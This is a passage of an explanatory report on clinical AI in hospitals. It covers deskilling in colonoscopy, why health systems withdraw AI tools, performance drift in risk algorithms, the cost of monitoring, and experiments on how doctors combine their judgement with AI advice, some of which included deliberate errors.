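An experienced endoscopist who has become careless can quickly become careful again, but a trainee who has always worked with AI detection boxes on the screen may have no earlier skill to recover. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* describes an editorial warning that AI could act as a crutch, hiding a trainee's weaknesses until it is taken away. The trainee's supervisor would see a good adenoma detection rate and have no reason to intervene.

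The software could also be good for training. A trainee who decides that a stretch of bowel is clear, then sees the software draw a box on it, gets the quick, specific feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought good intuition requires. But if she waits for the box before looking closely, she makes no judgement of her own for the software to correct.

The little evidence that exists is mildly encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI did better once they were working independently than those who had trained conventionally. The study included only six endoscopists, so ordinary differences in talent could account for the result. The inexperienced Norwegians didn't get worse after giving up AI, but each had already performed at least 100 colonoscopies without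 it, so their results are better evidence about adding AI to basic training than about starting with it on the first day.

### What hospitals do about it

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published the most detailed advice on keeping these skills. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, found no prospective studies to guide them, so they relied on expert opinion and a panel vote. In the vote, 93% agreed that clinicians should have basic competence in endoscopy before using AI, and 97% that endoscopists should learn not to rely on it exclusively. The curriculum makes no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or add it later, because the evidence was too limited.

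Some hospitals set their own limits on trainees' use of AI. Banner Health, based in Arizona, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Such a review could allow a tool for senior doctors but withhold it from juniors until they have shown they can manage without it. In colonoscopy, juniors would miss more polyps in the meantime, because inexperienced endoscopists seem to benefit most from the software.

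Clinicians can also reach their own view before seeing the tool's output, as the New York laboratory director does with his pathology slides. This works well for still images, but during a colonoscopy the software's boxes appear as the camera moves, so the clinician would have to inspect the bowel once without the software and again with it. This would take longer and be unpleasant for the patient, and few clinics could do it routinely.

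AI-free sessions are easier to arrange, since they only require turning the software off, but they may preserve less skill than their supporters hope. The Polish endoscopists were in effect already having them, as they performed 648 of their 1,382 colonoscopies without the software after it was introduced. If AI did cause their ADR to fall, working without it almost half the time was not enough to prevent the decline. Perhaps they would have stayed more alert if they had seen their unaided results each month.

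AI-free sessions are still useful for measurement, as unaided readings would be in mammography. Mori and colleagues want hospitals to monitor the ADR before, during and after they introduce AI. But a hospital would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 22%. No single endoscopist performs that many in occasional AI-free sessions, so the hospital would have to pool results across a department, and it could then easily miss one person who had got much worse.

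If the unaided rate did fall, Mori and colleagues suggest a washout period in which everyone works without AI. A recovery during this period would be fairly good evidence that the software had caused the fall. They say hospitals may then consider withdrawing the software, but a hospital should first check how many adenomas its endoscopists find with it on. If the gain with the software on is larger than the loss with it off, the hospital would do better to keep it and make sure it is always on.

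## Why health systems retire, block or refuse AI tools

Few of the AI tool withdrawals that health systems reported in 2025 and 2026 were based on a clinical finding, such as endoscopists becoming worse at finding polyps without the detection software. Executives more often mentioned low use, data security, a difficult installation or a competing product from Epic.

### The reasons executives give

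In late 2025, Becker's Hospital Review asked technology executives which AI tools they had retired. The table combines five of their answers with three other cases. Bruce lists Renown's cameras among the purchases technology chiefs regret. HealthTech's *Proving the Value of AI in Healthcare* (2025) describes the Kansas dictation tool, and ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026) covers Monument Health.

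| Health system | Tool | Reported reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baptist Health South Florida | Navigator that told patients where to seek care | Few users, unsuitable advice | Dropped |
| City of Hope, California | Commercial software for improving clinical notes | Data security and privacy | Built its own |
| FMOL Health, Louisiana | Billing tool | Installation much harder than promised | Cancelled before launch |
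| Mahaska Health, Iowa | Separate AI pilots | Unproven, or likely to duplicate Epic's tools | Stopped running them |
| MUSC Health, South Carolina | Tool for handling insurers' refusals to pay | Epic's version came out sooner | Chose Epic's |
| Renown Health, Nevada | Cameras to help prevent falls | Patients ignored it or Epic made it redundant | Dropped |
| University of Kansas Health System | Dictation tool | Did not work as intended | Replaced |
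| Monument Health, South Dakota and Wyoming | OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions | A doctor entered patients' data | Blocked |

Only Baptist Health's reason concerns the quality of advice about a patient's care. Four of the eight tools helped with notes, billing or insurance, so they were not AI decision tools. City of Hope, Kansas and MUSC each went on to use a different AI product for the same task.

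Baptist Health's navigator was supposed to direct patients to the right level of care, but fewer than 100 people used it each month. According to Becker's Hospital Review, it sent them to urgent or emergency care nine times out of ten, although they had better options. Software that sends nearly everyone to emergency care will rarely miss an emergency, so its makers may have preferred to err in this direction. But worried patients can go to an emergency department without any software, so the navigator was useful only if it could tell some of them that they didn't need to go.

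Because few patients used the navigator, it misdirected at most about 90 a month. Low use was also a sufficient reason to drop the tool, regardless of the quality of its advice. If thousands of patients had used it, Baptist Health would have had a much stronger clinical reason to withdraw it, but a weaker commercial one.

These eight cases probably make clinical reasons look rarer than they are. The trade press mostly interviews chief information officers, who deal with contracts, installation and security and so mention those. Executives also have good legal reasons not to tell a reporter that a tool harmed patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some hospitals paused or limited generative AI after it gave inaccurate information or unhelpful replies to patients. Still, hospitals rarely give a clinical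 reason as clear as the one UC Davis gave for dropping the BioButton.

### Monument Health and OpenEvidence

Monument Health blocked OpenEvidence after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patients' records while using it for clinical decisions. OpenEvidence searches the medical literature and writes answers to clinicians' questions. It is free to doctors, who can start using it without asking their hospital. Monument's chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, faced objections after restricting access, according to ICT&health's summary of a STAT report.

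The objections are easy to understand because many doctors use the tool routinely. A study in JAMA counted 271 million queries from 952,008 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, an average of 285 each. About a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and patient management, and 14% concerned diagnosis. The study did not examine whether the answers were right or patients did better.

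Protecting a patient's privacy can make an AI tool's advice less useful. The more a doctor reveals about the patient, the better the answer is likely to be. If she leaves out his kidney failure to protect his identity, the tool lacks the kind of information whose absence made the fluids dangerous in Hart's account.

Other health systems have dealt with this by officially giving the tool patient data. Mount Sinai signed a deal with OpenEvidence in March 2026. Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles followed in May with a version that takes account of a patient's earlier procedures, medicines, allergies and other illnesses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*. US privacy law allows a hospital to share such details with a supplier that signs a contract to protect them. *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to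 Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the company offers such contracts to all US health systems and charges nothing for the licence or for connecting the tool to the record. Accepting the offer would remove most of Monument's reason for the block, but it would not make the tool's answers more accurate.

Palmer (2026) reports in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* that researchers at NYU Langone Health tested general language models against tools made for clinicians, including OpenEvidence, on three sets of clinical questions, and the clinical tools did worse. A tool that does worse than the best general models may still be better than what a busy doctor could look up in the same time. But the result is relevant to any hospital deciding whether to use OpenEvidence, although Monument's reported reason for blocking it was unrelated to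 accuracy.

A block also doesn't stop a Monument doctor from opening the free version on her own phone, where the hospital can't see what she types. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* suggests that unapproved use is common, but the 72% figure comes from a survey commissioned by Imprivata, which sells access-control software, and it concerns AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Only 28% of respondents' organisations had deployed agents, and another 44% were piloting them. Those add up to exactly 72%, so either every organisation deploying or piloting agents had bypassed its IT department, or some respondents read the question loosely.

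### Redundant tools and weak pilots

Bob Berbeco, chief information officer of the single-hospital system Mahaska Health, decided against isolated pilots that hadn't been shown to work in ordinary clinical practice or that Epic was likely to duplicate. Much larger systems have made similar decisions. Houston Methodist once ran about 25 pilots at a time and now focuses on a few big suppliers and on uses that have already worked, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems embed AI into enterprise strategy*.

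Replacing separate AI tools with ones built into the patient record system is sensible, because each separate tool needs its own contract, security review and connection to the record, and someone has to keep checking it. But being built in is no evidence that a tool works. The first Epic Sepsis Model spread to hundreds of hospitals largely because it was already in their record systems. A hospital that replaces a small company's product with Epic's still has to test Epic's on its own patients.

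MultiCare, a health system in Washington state, chose more carefully. It had about 550 clinicians try three companies' AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. It then compared the clinicians' time in patients' charts, after-hours work, productivity and billing. Hospitals could compare sepsis alerts or image-reading tools in much the same way, but while a doctor can check a scribe's note against her memory of the visit, an error in a risk score may not become apparent for days.

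Priti Patel, chief medical information officer of John Muir Health in California, said that some of its AI pilots had led to unexpected results, poor adoption, weaker outcomes than projected or worries about cost. Other systems dropped tools for similar reasons, but John Muir kept these pilots because the vendors seemed to be improving them in response to its feedback, and because adopting AI takes time.

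The history of Epic's sepsis model is evidence for both policies. The second version was much better than the first, so waiting for a vendor to improve a tool sometimes works. But hospitals that kept the first version running while they waited had years of poor alerts. John Muir's policy would be safest for a decision tool if the hospital ran the tool without showing clinicians its output until it improved. The hospital would also need to name in advance the result and the date that would end the pilot, because a vendor can always promise that the next version will be better.

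### Retirements during rapid growth

AI use has kept rising throughout these withdrawals. The figures below come from a federal analysis cited by Digital Health Insights, a TIAA Institute report cited in NewsBreak's *Healthcare AI adoption is raising new questions about clinical oversight*, and an American Medical Association survey cited in TechTarget's *How health systems are winning over late adopters of AI scribes*.

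| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| US nonfederal acute care hospitals with predictive AI in their records | 66% (2023) | 71% (2024) |
| Health systems that had implemented generative AI | 25% (late 2023) | 52% (late 2025) |
| Doctors who use AI | 38% (2023) | 81% (2026) |

Figures like these would barely change even if hospitals retired many of their tools, because a hospital that drops nine of its ten tools still counts as a user of AI. To find out whether hospitals are becoming more selective, researchers would have to count the tools that hospitals start and stop using, and nobody seems to publish such a count.

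Money probably affects which tools hospitals keep. *Why AI is good for our health but may hurt our wallets* (2024) points out that a licence for an AI scribe adds a cost to a hospital's technology budget but brings in no new payment, because it isn't medical care. Other tools recover money from insurers. About 1,000 hospitals use Epic's software for drafting appeals against denied claims, and Mount Sinai estimates that similar tools bring it an extra $12 million a year. Executives can see that money in the accounts within months, but a revenue report won't show the benefit of a tool that prompts a doctor to have a difficult conversation, even though that tool may do more good.

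Health systems are more cautious about letting AI act by itself. Technology leaders told Bruce in October 2026 that they still refuse some uses. TechTarget's *Health AI offers solid ROI, but threatens workforce cuts* describes a survey of 226 executives by the investor Bessemer Venture Partners and the consultancy Bain. The survey gives a rough idea of the limits most organisations set. In it, 67% of respondents reported using partly or fully autonomous agents for billing and payment, 49% for front-office work such as scheduling, and only 4% for clinical work.

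Some of the gap between 67% and 4% must reflect the far larger number of billing agents on the market, rather than hospitals refusing clinical ones. The sponsors also profit when health systems buy AI, and the respondents included insurers and drug companies. But these problems can't fully explain a gap that large. Most organisations that trust software to handle disputes with insurers don't trust it to treat patients unsupervised.

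### Objections without withdrawal in the NHS

Doctors' objections don't always stop a tool from being used. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS Foundation Trust in London developed a language model tool that picks out diagnoses, test results and other details from a patient's record to help write the discharge summary, the letter that tells a general practitioner what happened in hospital. The trust has used it since August 2025, and the NHS plans to offer it nationally through its Federated Data Platform, which brings hospitals' data together, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026).

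An advisory group saw the tool demonstrated in September 2025. Its members worried that it might lose information important for later care, asked whether the medicines regulator had classified it as a medical device, and wanted more evidence of safety before it spread further. The Royal College of GPs wants an independent evaluation in a range of real settings, including hospitals under heavy pressure, with all the findings published. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, remained concerned about the speed of the rollout even after officials assured it that a human would sign off every letter. As of March 2026, the trust was still using the tool and the national plan remained in place.

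A doctor's sign-off catches false statements more reliably than omissions. A hospital doctor will notice if the letter wrongly says her patient is diabetic. If it leaves out an abnormal scan that needs repeating in three months, she will catch the omission only if she remembers the scan or rereads the record, and rereading the record is the work the tool was meant to save. The GP who receives the letter is even less likely to notice the omission, and if he doesn't, he won't arrange the repeat scan.

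Stanford researchers found that language models made errors in 35% of their summaries of patients' histories even in the best case, according to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*. The models tested are now old, and Chelsea and Westminster's tool may do far better. Tired junior doctors also leave things out of discharge letters, and the Royal College allows for this by asking only for proof that the tool is at least as safe and effective as the present process. This is again an argument about evidence, and a trust that had such proof could settle most of the dispute by publishing it.

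### Penn Medicine's mortality predictor

The University of Pennsylvania Health System measured the performance of one of its AI tools and found that it had become worse at a clinical task. The algorithm predicts which cancer patients are likely to die, then prompts their oncologists to talk with them about treatment and the end of life. Oncologists know they should have these conversations but don't always remember. Without one, a patient may go through a last round of chemotherapy that she would have declined.

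During the COVID-19 pandemic, the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting who would die, according to a 2022 study led by Ravi Parikh, an oncologist now at Emory University. The decline was discovered in a routine technical check. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one.

A seven-point decline can affect many people at a large cancer centre. If the figure refers to sensitivity, the algorithm would have missed seven more of every 100 patients who died than it would have before. Missing 200 more patients this way would require about 2,900 deaths among the patients it scored, which is plausible for a big health system over a long pandemic.

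The missed prompts outnumber the patients who were worse off as a result. Some oncologists will have had the conversation anyway, and some patients will have wanted more chemotherapy afterwards. Parikh said only that the conversations might have prevented unnecessary treatment. Nobody has published a count of patients whose care would have been different.

Oncologists don't seem to have been the first to notice the decline. At Michigan, nurses complained because the sepsis model sent too many alerts. At Penn, the problem was missing prompts, and a doctor can't easily notice a reminder that never arrives. The doctors most affected were those who relied on the reminder because they tended to forget. Clinical judgement therefore protects much better against a tool's false alarms than against its failures to alert, as in colonoscopy.

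### The same problem in veterans' hospitals

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* describes a similar decline in CAN, an algorithm the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationally to identify patients at high risk of hospitalization or death. Between 2016 and 2021, its sensitivity and PPV fell, and it wrongly flagged a larger share of low-risk patients. These changes were pronounced during the pandemic.

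The study partly explains this. Hospital admissions and deaths, taken together, became less common among the patients CAN scored, which by itself lowers a tool's PPV, as in the invented sepsis example. But a change in prevalence wouldn't make the algorithm flag a larger share of healthy patients unless patients' recorded characteristics also changed. Those characteristics did change during the pandemic, with abrupt shifts in visits and laboratory tests, for example. If a model has learned that people with few recent blood tests are usually healthy, it may underestimate the risk to a sick man who is staying at home to avoid infection.

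The veterans' system also uses CAN to decide which patients count in a measure of palliative care, the treatment of symptoms and distress in serious illness. As the algorithm drifted, the measure shifted with it, so a hospital's care of dying patients could seem to get better or worse when the only change was in which patients the software flagged.

### What monitoring costs

Penn discovered its problem because it was checking for problems, which Parikh believes many institutions don't routinely do. One reason is the staff time required. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford, said that auditing two models there for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months.

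The hours come to 58 per model, so a hospital with 40 tools could audit each one this way every year with about 2,300 hours of work, slightly more than one full-time employee. That person might be hard to hire, since few AI specialists work in hospitals. The delay is more worrying than the hours. If an algorithm starts to fail just after an audit begins, and the auditors are using earlier data, the failure could affect patients for most of a year before anyone notices.

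Continuous checks can take much less work when the outcome is easy to record. A hospital can count the patients the Penn algorithm flags each month and later compare them with the patients who died. This would be harder for a sepsis alert, because researchers disagree about who had sepsis, and very hard for a tool like Watson, because there is no agreed right answer to check its advice against. A full fairness audit also has to compare groups of patients, some of them small.

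Choosing a tool well also takes a lot of resources. Researchers at Yale needed several days on a supercomputer to compare six early warning systems, which alert staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. They found huge differences between the products, so a hospital that took the one its records supplier offered might have done badly. Dana Edelson, who described the study, co-founded a company that makes one of the six.

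Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, overstated the problem when he said he did not believe that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. Michigan's researchers did it for Epic's sepsis model, and Ochsner checked the same model on its own patients before using it. But such studies are harder for a system like Mahaska, which has one hospital, than for Michigan, whose medical school has many people who can do them. Shah asked whether AI would still be viable if it improved care but raised its cost by 20%.

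### The argument from upkeep

The expense of monitoring supports a different argument for keeping clinicians' judgement central.

1. A tool can get worse without giving its users any sign.
2. Regular measurement is the only reliable way to find out.
3. Many hospitals can't afford to measure their tools, or don't.
4. In those hospitals, no decision should depend on the tool alone, and clinicians should be ready to work without it.

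A hospital can accept this even if its tools are excellent today and its doctors are no better than average. It also means the right amount of reliance on the same software varies between hospitals.

One objection to switching off an unmonitored tool is that hospitals rarely monitor doctors' unaided judgement either. Doctors forget things, get tired and fall behind the research, and few hospitals keep a monthly record of how often an oncologist raises the end of life with a dying patient. A hospital that switches off a tool whose decline it never measured may end up relying on judgement whose weaknesses it doesn't measure either.

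Suppose, for illustration, that oncologists have the conversation with 20 of every 100 dying patients without an algorithm, 50 with a good one, and 45 with one that has deteriorated. A hospital that retired the algorithm because it couldn't afford the checks would give up at least 25 conversations to avoid the risk of losing five. Penn's algorithm was probably worth keeping even at its worst, and Penn still uses it.

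The reply works because Penn's tool only adds to what oncologists would do anyway. If oncologists began to take the lack of a prompt to mean that a patient had plenty of time, the tool could reduce the number of conversations to below 20, and the decline would then be dangerous. So the argument is strongest against tools used to rule out cases that clinicians would otherwise review, such as software that clears low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. A hospital that can't monitor such a tool shouldn't use it. An unmonitored reminder is safer to keep, as long as staff know it will miss people.

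### How often anyone notices an error

More than 90% of health systems have deployed AI from outside suppliers, but only 44% have a dedicated platform for testing it first, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Most health systems lack dedicated AI testing platforms*. Hospitals that test less find fewer clinical problems, and so withdraw fewer tools because of them. The shortage of clinical reasons in executives' accounts may therefore reflect how hospitals check their tools more than how well the tools work.

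There is less evidence about checks after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies in which nearly all the projects involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for them to keep overseeing the tool once it was in use. Yesil concludes that oversight ends when the software goes live. But the review is better evidence of a gap in what people publish than in what hospitals do, because researchers often write up a project around the time of its launch and may leave out routine monitoring that a hospital does later.

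In August 2026, ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical products, published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the year before the survey, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine per cent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

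The survey can't show how often AI makes mistakes, because its percentages count respondents, not outputs or patients. Nine per cent of the 124 respondents is about 11 people, and any of them may have seen only one error among many correct outputs. People whose job is to investigate errors will hear about more of them than most staff, and those who had already met a problem may have been more willing to answer. Respondents most often encountered AI scribes (37%), followed by decision support inside the patient record and clinical chatbots (31% each), so some of the errors probably concerned notes, not diagnosis or treatment.

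The most useful result may be that 35% weren't sure whether they had encountered an error, since hospitals rely on these people to know about errors. ECRI published the survey to promote an expanded service that lets staff report AI errors confidentially and investigates each report. The service should help with errors like the fabricated references that a Mayo Clinic cardiologist received, because a colleague noticed that the studies didn't exist. It would have done little for Penn's patients, because doctors can't report a missing prompt if they didn't know to expect it.

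## Experiments comparing doctors, AI and the two together

Hospitals usually rely on clinicians to catch AI tools' mistakes. But clinicians can also reject correct advice, so their review can make decisions worse. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors the same cases with and without AI, sometimes with deliberate errors in the advice, and comparing the doctors' results with those of the AI alone.

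### When review helps

Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and a doctor who reviews all its outputs corrects half of those errors. She rescues five cases. The tool was right in the other 90, so if she wrongly overturns more than five of them, or about 5.6%, she would have done better to accept everything. In general, review improves accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*,

where *e* is the share of cases the tool gets wrong, *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *w* is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns.

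The more accurate a tool is, the fewer of its correct outputs a doctor can overturn before her review adds more errors than it removes. If the tool is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and she corrects half of its errors, the limit is about 1% of its correct outputs. If it is wrong in 30, the limit is about 21%. A doctor who improves the results of a poor tool can therefore worsen those of a good one.

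The formula wrongly treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as an unnecessary recall, a radiologist who catches one cancer the tool missed but adds five unnecessary recalls has reduced the total harm, even though she has lowered the accuracy. The formula also compares doctors using the tool with the tool alone, while many hospitals only want to know whether doctors do better with the tool than without it.

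*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than the better of the two working alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Across the experiments, the combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Someone who is worse than a tool at a task is usually also bad at recognising which of its answers are wrong.

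### Radiologists and wrong labels

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

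The most experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The least experienced graded 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. These percentages are the values of *c* and *w* in the formula, and *e* is 30% because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Wrong labels corrected | Correct labels overturned | Most they could overturn before review did harm |
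|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 8.5% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 10.6% |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 19.5% |

Anyone who accepted all 40 labels would have got 70% right. By the same calculation, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced ones about 71%, so only the very experienced group did better than the labels, and only slightly.

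Despite two limitations, the experiment is good evidence that experience reduces automation bias without removing it. No hospital would knowingly buy a tool that was wrong 30% of the time, and radiologists would have stopped trusting one after working with it for a month. Good radiologists also often disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories, so some of these mistakes would have made no difference to the patient.

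*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment on brain scans, in which experience gave more protection against AI errors. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of healthy scans as clearly normal. When AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) on the same scans, they rated only 23% as clearly normal. Very experienced readers rated 63% as clearly normal in both cases. That result comes from just 30 readings, so the study may have missed a small effect on them.

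In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of sudden breathing failure, with chest X-rays. The clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time on their own. Seeing a standard model's predictions raised this by about 3 percentage points, or about 4 if a heat map also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

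The researchers also built biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. When clinicians saw a biased model's predictions, their accuracy fell about 11 points below the unaided level. When they also saw the heat map, it fell about 9 points, a difference that could be chance. The map highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so clinicians could have used it to spot the fault, but most didn't. *AI Consilium* (2026), which proposes a test for AI second opinions, recommends measuring how persuasive an answer is separately from whether it is correct.

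Radiologists can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their readings, but on average the predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions improved readings when they were confident but made them worse when they were uncertain.

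Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own impression. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. If a faint shadow looks like pneumonia to the radiologist and also raises the AI's estimate, she may count the same evidence twice. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, hospitals should send most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist using AI.

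*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, notes that people expected radiologists and software to catch each other's errors, but that recent studies have raised doubts about whether they do.

### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that started most of the current debate. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases, which were based on real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, given the cases three times, had a median score of 92%.

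The scoring may have favoured the model. Doctors had to name three possible diagnoses and list the findings for and against each. The final diagnosis was worth only two of the 19 points, and a language model can write a complete list of findings much faster than a doctor with nine minutes per case. The researchers also refined their prompt beforehand, while nine of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 had used ChatGPT at most once. GPT-4's score is based on only six cases, and the margin of error for its lead over the doctors without it runs from 2 to 30 percentage points.

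A follow-up trial suggests that inexperience was a large part of the problem. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors the same cases, but told them exactly how to paste each one into a customised GPT-4. One group consulted it from the start. The other wrote down their own answers first, then received the AI's opinion and a summary of where the two agreed and disagreed. *RareLens* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a system that handles rare diseases from first suspicion onwards, and counts a result as a success only if every stage was right.

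| Experiment | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| *RareLens* | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

(The abstract by Everett and colleagues gives 90% for the AI alone, while their results give 87%. Neither differs from the doctors with AI by more than chance could explain.)

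The AI alone has the highest score in every row. The *RareLens* figures are the most striking, because doctors using the system succeeded less than half as often as the system alone, but about 12 times as often as doctors without it. A patient with a rare disease would therefore benefit greatly from either the system alone or a doctor using it.

Language models also help with decisions about what to do next, which seldom have a single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 doctors, those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher than those without. *AI Consilium* adds that the doctors with GPT-4 took longer and didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone. It also cites meta-analyses from 2026 in which doctors with language models outperformed unaided doctors on average for several kinds of diagnostic question, though results varied widely and there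 was a substantial risk that disappointing studies went unpublished.

### What happens when the model is wrong

These averages combine cases where the advice helped with cases where it misled. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) separates them. Forty-six doctors answered questions unaided, then again with a language model's advice, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by nearly five to one, or roughly 15 answers in every 100 compared with three.

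Doctors trusted the model's advice more when it came with a supporting citation, whether the advice was right or wrong. When they were wrong and the model was right, they took its advice 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. A citation therefore gives doctors little protection unless they read the source, and the family doctor in Georgia usually doesn't.

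Training in AI doesn't solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. The researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for one group. About 70% of each group looked at the advice, and the group given the errors scored significantly lower, even though these doctors knew that language models make mistakes. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better unaided.

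Warnings about individual answers seem to work better than general training. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy on tests and a green, amber or red light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations, although the confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

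The researchers set the lights by averaging ratings from three other language models, so the doctors' help came partly from more AI. The deliberate errors may also have been easy for other models to recognise. If all the models had learned the same outdated guideline, they would probably make the same mistake, and the light would be green.

A doctor can also become more confident without becoming more accurate. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings after seeing AI output. They changed the category for several reasons, including that the AI had pointed to something they had missed. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A supervisor couldn't tell from a trainee's confidence whether she had looked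 at the image again.

### Written cases and real patients

Nearly all of these experiments began with a written case. If the case says that a man has a fever, a new heart murmur and tiny haemorrhages under his fingernails, somebody has already listened to his heart, looked at his hands and decided that the findings were worth recording. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without doctors. A written case about Hart's patient would have mentioned the dialysis catheter, which Hart had to notice for himself.

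People without medical training have trouble giving a language model the right facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* tested 1,298 people on ten medical scenarios, and those who had a model's help did noticeably worse than the model alone. The participants were not doctors, but the result is a reason for caution in using a model's solo score to predict how well it will work when people use it.

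Some newer systems collect the facts themselves. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which interviews patients by text, with 100 real patients of a Boston clinic. Each patient typed answers to its questions up to five days before an urgent appointment. A doctor watched each conversation on a shared screen, ready to stop it, but none had to. The patient's own doctor then received the transcript and a list of possible diagnoses.

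Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up what had been wrong with each patient. AMIE's list included the right diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it in the top three in 75%. Doctors who didn't know which lists came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the clinic's doctors, and its plans as equally safe. They rated the clinic doctors' plans as more practical and better value.

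That is an impressive result for software that couldn't examine anyone or order tests. However, clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or didn't have English as their main language. The clinic's doctors read AMIE's transcript before seeing the patient, so their diagnoses don't show how well they would have done without it. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger study with random assignment as the next step.

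There is some evidence that doctors who see real patients don't simply copy a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot called PreA interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used PreA, and could barely do better than guessing. The notes did not differ detectably in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is reassuring about automation bias, but it also means PreA's assessments made little difference to what specialists decided.

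### The trial in Nairobi

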